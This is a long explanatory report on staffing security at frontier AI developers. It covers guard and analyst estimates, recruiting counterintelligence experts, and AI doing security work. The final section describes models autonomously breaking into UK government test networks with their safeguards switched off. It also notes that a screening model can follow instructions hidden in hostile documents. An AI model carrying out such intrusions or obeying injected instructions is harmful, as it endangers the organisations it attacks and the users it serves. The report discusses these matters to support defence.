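The government may not have enough testers. In January 2022, the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, found that the military's cyber red teams were overstretched, according to Breaking Defense (2022). DOT&E lost nearly 100 civilian posts in 2025. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that congressional auditors found its remaining staff covering more programmes, or ones outside their expertise. In its report for the 2025 financial year, DOT&E called for investment in recruiting,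 training and keeping testers in fields that include cyber operations. The office oversees the testing of weapons and military systems, so its staffing problems are weak evidence about how many skilled attackers the NSA has. But they suggest that a promise of frequent testing needs its own staffing plan.

Gekker and colleagues think continuous assessment might be more valuable than periodic exercises. They point to the nuclear regulator, which keeps at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor site. Two resident testers couldn't imitate a large state operation, but they would know the system well and could check whether last month's repair was still in place.

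### A staffing estimate

The following illustrative estimate covers only guard posts, analysts' desks and staff rescreening, because simple arithmetic is enough to work out how many people these take.

A year has 8,760 hours. A full-time employee might work 1,750 of them, after holidays, illness and training. Keeping one post staffed all year therefore takes five people, and under a two-person rule it takes ten. The general formula is

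*N* = [8,760 × (*S* × *P* × *K* + *A*) + *F* × *T*] ÷ *H*

where *N* is the number of people needed, *S* the number of sites, *P* the posts at each site, *K* the people at each post, *A* the analysts' seats, *F* the personnel files checked in a year, *T* the hours spent on each file, and *H* the hours one person works in a year.

The imagined company has 2,000 employees and three sites. It rescreens everyone every 15 months, or 1,600 people a year.

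| Work | Calculation | People |
|---|---|---|
| Guard posts | 3 sites × 2 posts × 2 people, day and night | 60 |
| Analysts | 6 seats, day and night | 30 |
| Rescreening | 1,600 files × 20 hours | 18 |
| Total | | 108 |

The company needs 108 people before it hires a single engineer, tester or investigator.

Only parts of this estimate come from published requirements. RAND requires protection at all hours. Thiergart and colleagues require two authorised people in a Red Zone at all times. The 15-month interval falls between their limits of 13 and 18 months. The numbers of employees, sites, posts and seats are assumptions, as are the 20 hours per file and the 1,750 working hours.

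Halving or doubling each part shows how much it matters:

| Part of the estimate | Total if halved | Total if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| People on guard at any moment (12) | 78 | 168 |
| Analysts' seats (6) | 93 | 138 |
| Hours of rescreening (32,000 a year) | 99 | 127 |

The total depends mainly on how many sites need guards. Each site adds 20 people, whether it holds 50 researchers or 1,000, so a company with six sites would need 168 people. Putting everything on one site would reduce that to 68, which is another reason to simplify the system before staffing it.

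The two-person rule accounts for 30 of the 60 guards, but the draft leaves open details that affect how many guards the rule requires and how hard they are to staff. If technicians with the highest internal clearance already work in a room through the night, they may satisfy the rule without any extra guards. If the posts are inside the Red Zone, the guards need that clearance too, which makes them harder to find and replace.

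The estimate is also low in some ways. Adding a half-hour handover at each of the three daily shift changes would take about six more people. If a fifth of the staff leave each year, and each replacement needs six months of vetting and training, the company also has to employ about 11 people who can't yet work a shift.

### What the 108 leave out

Reviewing quarantined data could take more people than guarding the sites. In the earlier example, where software wrongly flagged one in a thousand of 10 million documents a day, the company needed more than 40 reviewers on any given day. Covering weekends, holidays and illness raises the total to about 70. That total would fall to seven if the software wrongly flagged one document in 10,000, and rise to almost 700 if it wrongly flagged one in 100.

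For a company that takes in so much outside data, the false-alarm rate therefore matters more than any number in the first table. Nobody yet knows what that rate would be for a screening system strict enough to catch a state's work. Checking only a tenth of the flagged documents would also reduce the number of reviewers needed to seven, but the company would have to discard the other nine-tenths or rely on automated checks for them.

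Inspecting devices takes fewer people. Checking 2,000 machines every week, at ten minutes each, would take about ten inspectors, or 20 if they worked in pairs.

RAND's SL3 rule sets the security team at 5 per cent of headcount, and its SL4 benchmark is about 100 people. Since SL4 includes everything in SL3, 100 is a minimum, and a company with more than 2,000 employees needs a larger team to meet SL4. A company with 4,000 employees, for example, needs 200. RAND sets no new team size for SL5.

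These teams probably don't include guards, whom RAND treats separately and says an outside security firm can supply. If the 30 analysts belong to a team of 100, adding 60 guards, 18 vetting officers, 70 data reviewers and ten inspectors brings the total to 258, equivalent to about 13 per cent of the company's workforce. The total could easily be wrong by a factor of two, mostly because the number of data reviewers is uncertain.

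Some of the 258 posts are harder to fill than others. Guards and vetting officers make up a large part of the total, and other industries employ many of both. The ten people whom RAND wants to have hands-on experience of capable state attackers may be hard to hire quickly, even for a company that can pay well.

### Comparing the estimate with other companies

Large companies sometimes publish the size of their security workforce, but they count very different things. In his April 2019 letter to shareholders, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said more than 3,000 employees worked on cybersecurity in some way. That was a little over 1 per cent of the bank's roughly 256,000 employees. In September 2024, Microsoft said it had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to work on its Secure Future Initiative, a programme to improve the security of its own systems and products.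 That was about 15 per cent of its workforce.

At a company with 2,000 employees, the bank's share would mean about 23 security staff and Microsoft's about 300. RAND's 5 per cent and the estimate of 258 both fall within that range, but it is too wide to confirm either figure.

Part of the gap comes from what each company does. Microsoft sells software that much of the world depends on, so many of its engineers were fixing products for customers. A bank spends much of its security effort on fraud and criminals. The bank's figure is also more than seven years old, and neither figure measures how many people could handle an OC5 operation.

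A percentage of total headcount is a poor guide to the size of the security workforce, because much of the work doesn't grow with the number of employees. Three sites need the same guards whether the company employs 500 people or 5,000. A small company with valuable weights may therefore need a far larger share of its staff in security than a bank does. The number of sites, the amount of data coming in and the grade of attacker are better starting points.

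### Signs of understaffing

A growing backlog of unread alerts is an obvious sign of understaffing, but managers can miss it if they only count closed alerts. A team that receives 200 alerts a day and properly investigates 190 looks almost fully staffed, but after three months it has 900 waiting, nearly five days' work. Analysts under pressure may then close alerts without reading them, which removes the backlog from the figures. The age of the oldest open alert is harder to disguise, and a supervisor can reinvestigate a few closed alerts to check the original findings.

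Late patches can also be a sign of understaffing. Under RAND's rule, outdated devices lose access, so any device that misses a patch should be locked out. If updates are late and everyone is still working, somebody has switched off the rule or stopped enforcing it. The security team may have done this because it had nobody available to help locked-out staff.

Exceptions to security rules accumulate unnoticed. An engineer needs a program that isn't on the approved list, or a temporary connection for a repair, and a tired reviewer approves it for a week. Unless someone checks again, the exception can stay in place for a year. RAND recommends that access permissions expire unless someone renews them, which helps, but a reviewer who renews 300 in an afternoon can't have checked them properly. A company can set an end date for each exception and count those still open after it.

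Repeated tests give the clearest evidence of whether a company has the capacity to fix its weaknesses. If the red team finds a weakness in March and gets in by the same route in September, the company has not properly fixed it. A few weaknesses may remain because fixing them requires new hardware. But if most of the remaining ones are simple, such as an account with too much access, the defenders probably have too little time or authority to fix them.

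A patch may be late because nobody was free to test it, or because a product manager refused to stop the service for an hour. Managers have to find out which, because the remedies differ. They can do so by recording the reason for every missed deadline, which takes a few seconds. If most of the reasons are refusals, hiring more staff won't prevent most of the delays, because the new staff will be refused permission too.

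Targets can hide all of these problems. Gekker and colleagues warn that organisations tend to improve the numbers that auditors check without improving their security. A company that gives each analyst a quota of alerts to close, for example, could get a clean report even if the analysts have stopped investigating them properly. An unannounced test is harder to game, because the result depends on whether the team catches the testers.

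## Recruiting from a small pool of specialists

The hardest people for AI developers to recruit are those who have defended an organisation against a capable state, and engineers who know both security and the machines used to train models. RAND recommends ten people with experience of state attackers at SL4, so five leading developers would need 50 if each followed that recommendation. Whether 50 is a lot depends on how many such people exist and who employs them now.

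### About 120 people

Chaver estimated that about 120 people had done significant work on securing AI infrastructure with extreme risks in mind. Many of them presumably had other work too, because she put the total effort at only 40 to 60 full-time posts. She listed the organisations active in each area, then estimated how many people at each contributed to relevant projects.

| Area | Estimated contributors |
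|---|---|
| Keeping weights and algorithms secret | 30–40 |
| Preventing tampering with models | 30–50 |
| Verifying what a data centre's chips are computing | 20–30 |
| Working safely with AI agents that nobody fully trusts | 5–15 |
| Controlling who can use models, and stopping large-scale use of stolen ones | 2–10 |
| Detecting AI systems that run without permission | 1–5 |

The ranges add up to between 88 and 150 people, with a midpoint of about 120. The first two areas, which are closest to the work of keeping states out, have 60 to 90 contributors, or the equivalent of perhaps 20 to 45 full-time posts if these people divide their time like the rest. By comparison, Chaver counted 150 to 200 people working on the security of critical infrastructure such as power grids, a field she considers relatively well resourced.

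Chaver describes her investigation as relatively shallow and says she probably missed independent and unpublished work. Her estimate must also leave out most of the developers' own security staff. Anthropic's team had a few dozen members in early 2024 and was due to double, which would account for most of the 40 to 60 full-time posts in her estimate. Intelligence officers who deal with state attackers every day but have never worked on AI are presumably missing too. The estimate therefore covers people who are working out how to protect advanced AI, and gives little indication of how many others could do the job after a few months at an AI company.

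Chaver found the greatest shortage among mid-career security engineers from AI companies, national security agencies or hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest cloud data centres). She also found shortages of engineers with deep experience of machine-learning systems and hardware, and of people who could write technical standards and persuade companies and officials to adopt them. She adds that groups developing new defences need testers who can attack them as skilfully as a state would.

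These shortages also slow work outside the AI companies. According to Chaver, policy researchers have proposed many defences that no outside organisation is turning into usable products. She suggests that more people with leadership experience should found organisations to do this. An engineer who built one good product there could help several developers, whereas one on a company's security team mostly helps that company.

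Security teams also have to compete with product teams for hardware engineers. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found that OpenAI had 21 open roles for its chip development programme in March. Companies that follow the draft SL5 standard need people with similar skills who can specify secure accelerators. A company that designs its own chips can at least ask its engineers to include security features that other companies have to request from a supplier.

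### Whom the developers are hiring

In 2022, Anthropic's security team consisted of two part-timers. To build it up, the company hired Jason Clinton, who had long experience at Google, to lead it. Clinton also ran a reading group to train more security engineers, which Ladish praised in his talk.

Developers have since begun hiring people to catch spies. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reported figures that Reuters compiled using workforce data from Revelio Labs.

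| Company | Counterintelligence hires in 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | Not reported | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | Not reported | Not reported | 16 |

Anthropic hired 56 people for this work in three years, though some may have left. Some of the figures may also count job openings rather than people. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese account of the hiring, gives the same numbers for Anthropic and OpenAI in words that could mean either. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a single listing might lead to one hire, ten or none, so the growth is more certain than the totals.

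The hiring was probably only partly a reaction to the autumn's scandals. In October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a listening device in a company conference room, and in November Nvidia's chief executive lost his job over an affair with a suspected Chinese spy. Most of the year had passed by then, and Anthropic's hiring had also grown the year before.

Revelio found that most salaries were between $200,000 and $500,000, and Ma's headline mentions only the top of that range. According to Huxiu, the heads of security at top companies can make $1 million to $4 million a year, including shares.

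OpenAI's job adverts suggest that it now wants more experienced investigators who can lead complicated investigations lasting several months. Huxiu reports that in early 2024 OpenAI was looking for an insider-risk investigator with at least three years' experience, for $140,000 to $275,000. More recently, OpenAI advertised for a *Senior Global Security Investigator* with at least eight years in counterintelligence, insider risk or related work, offering $230,400 to $500,000 plus shares. The two jobs differ in seniority, so the adverts don't show how much pay has risen for someone with the same experience.

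Other posts are just as demanding. Anthropic wants its threat-intelligence engineer to have at least five years' experience at an organisation facing sophisticated attackers, detailed knowledge of particular state or criminal groups, and the ability to write production-quality code. It has also advertised for a principal threat intelligence lead to help protect it from the most advanced states. In *Security engineer insider threat detection and response*, OpenAI also asks for five years' experience and says it wants mid-level and senior candidates.

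Requiring several rare skills in one person quickly shrinks the pool of candidates. Suppose there are 2,000 experienced threat analysts, a tenth of whom know a particular state's hackers well and a tenth of whom can write production-quality code. If the two skills are unrelated, only 20 people have both. A company could instead hire two people, one from the 200 who know that state's hackers and one from the 200 who can program. That costs a second salary and gives one more person access to sensitive systems, but the company can start the work much sooner.

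Huxiu argues that AI companies have to recruit from intelligence and police work because security clearances, knowledge of state hackers and experience of insider investigations come mostly from those fields. Recent hires fit this argument. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community to watch for risks among its staff. In August 2025, OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security.

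The best-known recruits do less to fill the gap than their prominence suggests. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board, and David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA, advises Anthropic. They can help a company reach officials in Washington and help persuade its chief executive to take espionage seriously, but the company still needs other people to investigate security alerts at any hour.

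Fast hiring is also risky because spies can apply. In a filing before it listed its shares in November 2026, Anthropic wrote that people using false identities had tried to get jobs there and that it expected more to try. A planted security engineer could be especially damaging because the job may show them what the company monitors and what it misses. A company that relaxes its checks to fill a security post could be less secure than if it had left the post empty.

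### The general shortage is a poor guide

For years, the usual evidence for a shortage of security workers was an estimate by ISC2, an association that certifies them. ISC2 asked security staff how many people their organisations needed to be properly secure, then subtracted the number of people working in the field. In 2024 it estimated that the world needed 10.2 million security workers and had 5.5 million, a gap of about 4.7 million.

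This gap measured what respondents thought their employers needed, including posts that no employer was willing to pay for. ASIS International's *Cyber Practitioners Look to Become More Strategic, Build Non-Technical Skill Sets* reports that in 2024 the workforce grew by only 0.1 per cent while the gap grew by 19 per cent, so almost all of the gap's growth came from respondents saying they needed more people. New job adverts were falling in many countries, including the United States.

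ISC2 has dropped the estimate. Its *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), which surveyed 16,029 people, explains that respondents in the last two years were more concerned about skills shortages than staff shortages. The share reporting critical or significant skills needs on their teams rose from 44 per cent in 2024 to 59 per cent in 2025, while the share who thought their team was the right size rose from 30 to 34 per cent.

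Much of the remaining shortage comes from tight budgets. A third of respondents said their organisation couldn't afford enough security staff, and 24 per cent reported layoffs in security. When ISC2 asked what caused skills shortages, 30 per cent said they couldn't find people with the right skills, and 29 per cent said they lacked the budget to hire enough people. A leading AI developer has much more trouble finding people with the right skills than paying for them.

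Job adverts suggest a less severe shortage than the older workforce gap estimate. CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) counted 235,786 US security job adverts in the first nine months of 2026, down 26.4 per cent on the year before. Zorz (2026), in *The cyber talent shortage?*, noted that this was a four-year low and that compliance work made up a growing share of the adverts. CyberSN, a staffing firm, counts adverts rather than people, so the fall could mean that employers need fewer staff, have less money or fill more posts without advertising them.

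Demand is also shifting towards different skills. Coker's *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double* (2026) reported a sharp rise in demand for people who know both cybersecurity and AI. SANS's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), based on a survey of about 1,000 people, found that 60 per cent of organisations thought their teams lacked the right skills. SANS sells training, so it has an interest in finding a skills gap, but ISC2's respondents gave much the same answer.

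None of these figures measures how many people can defend against a state attacker. The surveys cover ordinary employers, and according to a comment on a career guide by Jarrah Bloomfield, many companies and security professionals explicitly don't try to defend against states. The totals are also too large for a small group to change them noticeably. If one security worker in 1,000 had the necessary skills, there would be 5,500 such people in the world. Doubling the need for them would add only about 0.1 per cent to a gap of 4.7 million.

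The weak general job market helps developers fill some posts. A third of ISC2's respondents in cloud services reported security layoffs at their organisations, so experienced cloud engineers may be easier to hire than they were a few years ago. These engineers can patch software, manage accounts and read logs, and some could also learn to do the harder work.

### How soon a recruit is useful

Developers have four main sources of security specialists. The training times below are rough estimates based on what each group still has to learn, since nobody seems to have measured them. They exclude vetting, which adds time for every group.

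| Source | What recruits already know | What they have to learn | Time until they can work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | Defending very large networks and data centres | How researchers train and use models | 3 to 6 months |
| Intelligence agencies and police | How spies work, how to investigate people | The company's systems, the legal limits on a private employer | 3 to 12 months |
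| Retrained AI or infrastructure engineers | How the training systems work | How attackers think and operate | 1 to 2 years |
| Junior recruits | Basic computing, perhaps some IT support | Almost everything else | 5 to 8 years for senior posts |

Engineers from the largest cloud companies can probably start work on network security the soonest, because those companies run similar machines and face some of the same attackers. Few of these engineers will know how to recognise a foreign intelligence service's attempt to recruit an employee. A former counterintelligence officer knows this well but may not understand what a strange request to a training cluster means. Hiring one of each is therefore more useful than hiring two people from the same background.

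Former intelligence officers also have to adjust to fewer powers. They can't get a warrant to search a colleague's home or look up a foreign contact in a secret database. According to Huxiu, OpenAI's senior investigator works with the human resources, legal and IT departments and, when necessary, the police. Someone who has always relied on government powers may need months to learn what an employer is allowed to do.

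Retraining suits companies that already employ the right engineers. An engineer who built part of the training system knows which programs need to read the weights, which saves time when the company designs an enclave. Managers may resist, however, because their team loses a good engineer. Chaver's employer, Coefficient Giving, offers to fund people who want to move into the field, and she would like more courses on AI risk for security engineers.

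According to Bloomfield's guide for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, people usually enter security by taking a computing degree and then a junior security job, or by moving from IT support or software work. He advises spending the first few years at an employer that already has good security and experienced staff to learn from, such as a technology company, a bank or a specialist government organisation. Small organisations often can't spare anyone to teach a beginner.

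Training its own experts is a problem for a young AI company with an overworked security team. If it wants to train ten experts in five years and a fifth of its trainees leave each year, it would have to start with about 30, because only about a third would stay all five years. If one expert can teach three trainees, the company would already need ten experts, which is the total in RAND's SL4 benchmark.

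Training isn't wasted if the trainee leaves and protects another developer. But the first company has then paid to train its competitor's staff, so each company has a reason to let others do the training. ISC2's survey suggests this is common. A quarter of respondents said their organisations had no time or resources to train security staff, and 23 per cent blamed skills shortages on difficulty keeping people with sought-after skills. AI may also take over some of the simple work that beginners learn from.

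A few weeks of instruction can prepare a beginner to help review quarantined data or check devices, which gives experts more time for investigations. This training doesn't produce an expert within a year, but it may be the cheapest way to get more out of the experts a developer already has.

### What higher pay can do

A rich company could respond to the shortage of specialists by paying more. Ten specialists at $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year, and a leading developer could double their pay with little effect on its budget.

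Paying more should work for a single company, because some people will change jobs for twice the money. A company that refuses to pay the going rate has a pay problem, even if it blames a shortage. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs the security firm Insite Risk Management, told Reuters that demand exceeds the supply of people with relevant experience. Ma also quotes him as saying that AI companies have "snapped up a lot of security talent". Huxiu reports him as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic still can't find people, which is a stronger claim than that quote. His business may benefit from the impression of a shortage, but rising experience requirements and pay are consistent with what he says.

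Raising pay is less effective for developers as a group than for a single developer. If Anthropic hires an investigator from OpenAI, Anthropic's defences improve and OpenAI's get worse. A state needs to steal a leading model from only one of them, so the world may be no safer. To increase the total number of specialists in the AI industry, higher pay has to attract people from outside it, whose current employers may also need them.

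The US government is the obvious place to recruit these specialists. The Star's *US spy agency risks talent exodus amid morale slump, Trump fears* (2017), a Reuters report, put the NSA's annual attrition at just under 6 per cent of roughly 36,000 employees, or about 2,000 people a year. The 71 counterintelligence hires at Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia in 2026 would be about 3 per cent of that number. The attrition figure is old and includes retirements and every kind of job, but it suggests that AI companies could hire many people who would have left anyway.

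The loss could be much greater in a narrow speciality. If only 1 per cent of the NSA's staff had the experience that developers want, that would be 360 people. If five developers hired the 50 specialists they need between them, they would take almost one in seven. These specialists are also among those who could attack the companies' defences in the quarterly exercises that Nevo proposes. A developer that hired them could improve its defences while making it harder for the government to test those defences.

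Recent layoffs make this trade-off less severe. DiMolfetta reports in *Now accepting applications — for classified intel* that federal cuts put thousands of government employees and contractors out of work. Foreign intelligence services, especially China's, have approached some of them while posing as consulting firms, research groups or recruiters. A developer that hires a laid-off analyst does not take anyone from a current government job, and it may keep the analyst from accepting an offer from a foreign intelligence service.

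AI companies compete with well-funded friendly states for people who leave the US government. Zetter Zero Day's *UAE Recruiting US Personnel Displaced by DOGE to Work on AI* reports that a general from the United Arab Emirates proposed that an entire Pentagon technology team move to Abu Dhabi to work on AI for the defence ministry. The team worked on defence technology in general, so few of its members would have been ready to work as counterintelligence officers.

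Hiring security staff away from other private companies can help or hurt a developer, depending on which company loses them. A bank with 3,000 security staff can probably manage without one engineer. If the engineer was the only security expert at a company that makes parts for the developer's data centre, the developer may have weakened one of its own suppliers. The Australian firm that lost F-35 data had one IT person, and larger defence companies would have gained very little by hiring that person away.

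In the long run, higher pay should also persuade more people to train for this work. But someone who takes a junior job in 2027 won't have the eight years' experience that OpenAI asks of its senior investigator until 2035. Retrained engineers could be available by 2028 or 2029, when the SL5 Task Force hopes to have its highest level of security ready. Developers who want more specialists by then will get more of them by paying experienced staff to teach than by bidding against each other for the same few experts.

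Some experts want more than money. Bloomfield writes that security professionals often realise they make little difference, because many organisations care more about passing an audit than being secure. A company can attract experts who want their work to matter by giving its security team the power to refuse unsafe requests.

Companies and officials should also avoid counting the same person twice. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) discusses how the US government could quickly bring in outside technical experts during an AI-related security crisis. Many of the best candidates would probably be working at AI companies. If a state attacked those companies, the government and the companies would need the same people at the same time.

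## Having AI do part of the security work

A developer that can't hire enough security specialists can give some of the specialists' work to AI. Models do best on tasks where a computer can check the result, such as whether an attack succeeded or a repaired program still runs. They are less reliable at judging what is normal or what the company can tolerate switching off. AI can also add work, because it finds weaknesses faster than people can repair them.

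### Breaking into a test network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks without human help. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a small company network. The model succeeded in three of its ten attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

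AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier networks, it had no weak path for models to find, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had broken in on every completed run. The figures below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

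| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | None | – | – |

The models had advantages that a real attacker might lack. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start. Every run used the same network. The models can evidently get through a well-built network on their own, but nobody tested whether they could do it unnoticed.

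The price may matter most to a defender. At a salary of $500,000 a year, $168 pays for about 35 minutes of a specialist's time. A company could have a model attack a copy of its network every night for about $60,000 a year, and keep its human testers for break-ins, deception and the attacks the model can't carry out.

Some attacks are still beyond the models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 and 17 per cent. Neither solved any that Irregular grades as elite. The elite challenges are presumably closest to the work of the dedicated zero-day team RAND wants at SL5, so a company aiming for SL5 still has to hire such people. This may not be true for long, given how much the scores rose between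 the two models.

The same ability helps attackers. RAND's OC2 attacker, one broadly capable person with up to $10,000, could pay for 59 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, if that person could get a model this strong without safeguards. The leading states already have skilled people, so AI adds less to their skill, but it could let them run more of their best operations at once.

### From finding flaws to fixing them

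In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, in which companies that maintain important software use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in it. Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

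Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. It gave these figures for serious flaws:

| Stage by 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

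The last two rows include some flaws that Anthropic reported without a human check because the maintainers had asked for them directly. People had checked only a little over a quarter of the model's list of possible flaws, and nine in ten of those they checked were real. Maintainers had repaired only one in seven of the flaws reported to them.

Some of the delay was normal. Maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. But several maintainers told Anthropic they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic concluded that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had replaced finding them as the bottleneck. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the company says it will steadily shift its support towards those later steps.

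Outsiders have found these results hard to check. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the data "fishy" and objected to the lack of detail. VulnCheck, a security vendor, examined the project's public ledger after five months and found many discrepancies, though it agreed that AI is very useful for finding flaws. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, gives a lower repair rate of about 6 per cent, or 97 of 1,596 reported flaws. That total must include less serious flaws, since Anthropic had reported only 530 serious ones by the same date. Anthropic benefits if its model looks capable but not if repairs look slow, so its finding that repairs are slow is more credible than its finding that the model is capable.

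Patching has since sped up in some places. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than 1,000 flaws in one month this autumn.

Using AI to find flaws faster can increase the need for staff. Suppose, for illustration, that experts take 40 hours to find a flaw and 20 hours to check it, repair it and install the fix. Ten flaws a month then take 600 hours. If AI cuts the search to four hours of expert time per flaw, the same ten flaws take 240 hours, and the company needs fewer than half as many experts. But if the team keeps searching for 400 hours a month, it finds 100 flaws, which take another 2,000 hours to fix, bringing the total to 2,400 hours, four times what it was before AI.

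A company is usually better off knowing about the extra flaws that AI finds, since they already existed, but it may not be if it can't act on them. Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports official advice that finding flaws could even make security worse where teams have no process for ranking and fixing them. A list of 500 unrepaired flaws would also be useful to an attacker who stole it.

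### How much time AI saves

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes an exercise in which teams from across the UK government met every week to scan their organisations' public code with AI. They made 407 findings across nine organisations for £13,000 in model usage, or about £32 each. The findings included critical weaknesses that could have let attackers bypass a login or run their own code. The teams fixed all the critical weaknesses and saw no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407 findings.

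One team passed each codebase through six AI agents. The first sorted possible flaws, and each of the others read and challenged the previous agent's work. In one case, an agent downgraded a finding after discovering a backup mechanism. A team member still checked every line, confirmed whether the service was exposed, and dealt with the false alarms.

The £13,000 does not include these people's time, and nobody seems to have measured how long the same work would have taken without AI. *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats* (Witts, 2026) reports that Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said models were finding flaws that would previously have taken "weeks or months". That is an experienced official's impression, and it covers only the search for flaws. To work out how many staff it can do without, a developer would also have to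 time the checking and repair.

### Patches, rewritten code and proofs

A company can fix its own code faster than volunteers can fix theirs, because it doesn't have to write a report for a stranger and wait for a reply. Anthropic released a tool in public beta that scans customers' code and suggests repairs, and within three weeks its Claude Opus 4.7 model had helped patch over 2,100 flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. These counts don't separate serious flaws from minor ones, so comparing them with the 75 open-source patches exaggerates the difference.

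To patch a flaw, an engineer reproduces it, changes the code, confirms that the attack no longer works and checks that the change broke nothing else. AI can attempt all of these steps, and good automatic tests will catch many of its mistakes. On an isolated network, people still have to approve the patch and bring it in.

AI can also rewrite old programs. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to Congress, Meserole (2026) suggested using it to convert them into memory-safe languages, which stop a program from reading or writing memory it shouldn't. This removes a whole class of flaws. Engineers can check the new version by running it and the original on the same inputs and comparing the results, although a faithful copy will also reproduce any mistake in the old design. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI developers that sell these tools. If a company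 can do without a program, deleting it saves more work than rewriting it.

In formal verification, engineers state a property mathematically, for example that a server can never send out more than a fixed amount of data per hour. They then prove that the program has that property for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. Few companies write such proofs because they take a great deal of skilled work. AI should be well suited to writing them because a small program can check each proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

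People still have to choose which property to prove. A proof that software respects the data limit is no help if an attacker can reach the cable behind it, or if the engineers overlooked a second cable. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked formal verification ninth in importance among AI security priorities, and getting AI to write more secure code fifth. More secure code is needed partly because writing code with AI can also put flawed software into use faster.

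### Alerts, logs and incoming data

Meserole says AI agents can search large volumes of security data for suspicious patterns, rank alerts and write new detection rules. If a model closed 160 of a team's 200 daily alerts correctly, analysts could spend five times as long on each of the other 40.

The danger is that some of the 160 alerts the model closes are real. An intrusion might set off five alerts, but an intruder who makes one action look like routine maintenance can probably make the next four look routine too. This makes the model more likely to miss all five than if its errors were independent. With independent errors, a model that wrongly closed one real alert in ten would miss all five in only one of every 100,000 intrusions. Analysts therefore need to reinvestigate a random sample of closed alerts and examine those near the weights most closely.

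Faster triage reduces the number of staff needed only when AI does enough of the work to remove an entire round-the-clock seat, which takes five people to fill. Going from six seats to four would cut ten positions. Removing the last seat would cut five more, but then there would not always be someone awake to make a decision.

AI could save the most labor in screening incoming data. If a second model cleared nine-tenths of the documents that the first wrongly flagged, the earlier example would need seven reviewers instead of about 70. Both models might still miss carefully poisoned data.

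A model that reads hostile documents can end up following instructions hidden in them. Meserole suggests that for riskier work, no single agent should have all three of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. A screening model needs only the untrusted content, so its designers can withhold the other two.

### Why defenders adopt AI more slowly

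The main claim of NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* is that defenders can't use AI in the way attackers can. Dave Chismon, the NCSC official behind it, gave the reasons, which Martin (2026) sets out in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's program gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the malicious code runs or connects back to the attacker. A defender's program often gets no such signal. A night without alerts may mean that a new firewall rule worked, that nobody attacked, or that an intruder got past the rule undetected.

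Failure also hurts defenders more than attackers. A failed attack usually wastes a little of the attacker's time, while a faulty patch can cut off every employee who works remotely. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. Chismon wrote that some boards would see a defensive mistake that knocks the company offline as much like a successful attack, though they could at least complain to the defender.

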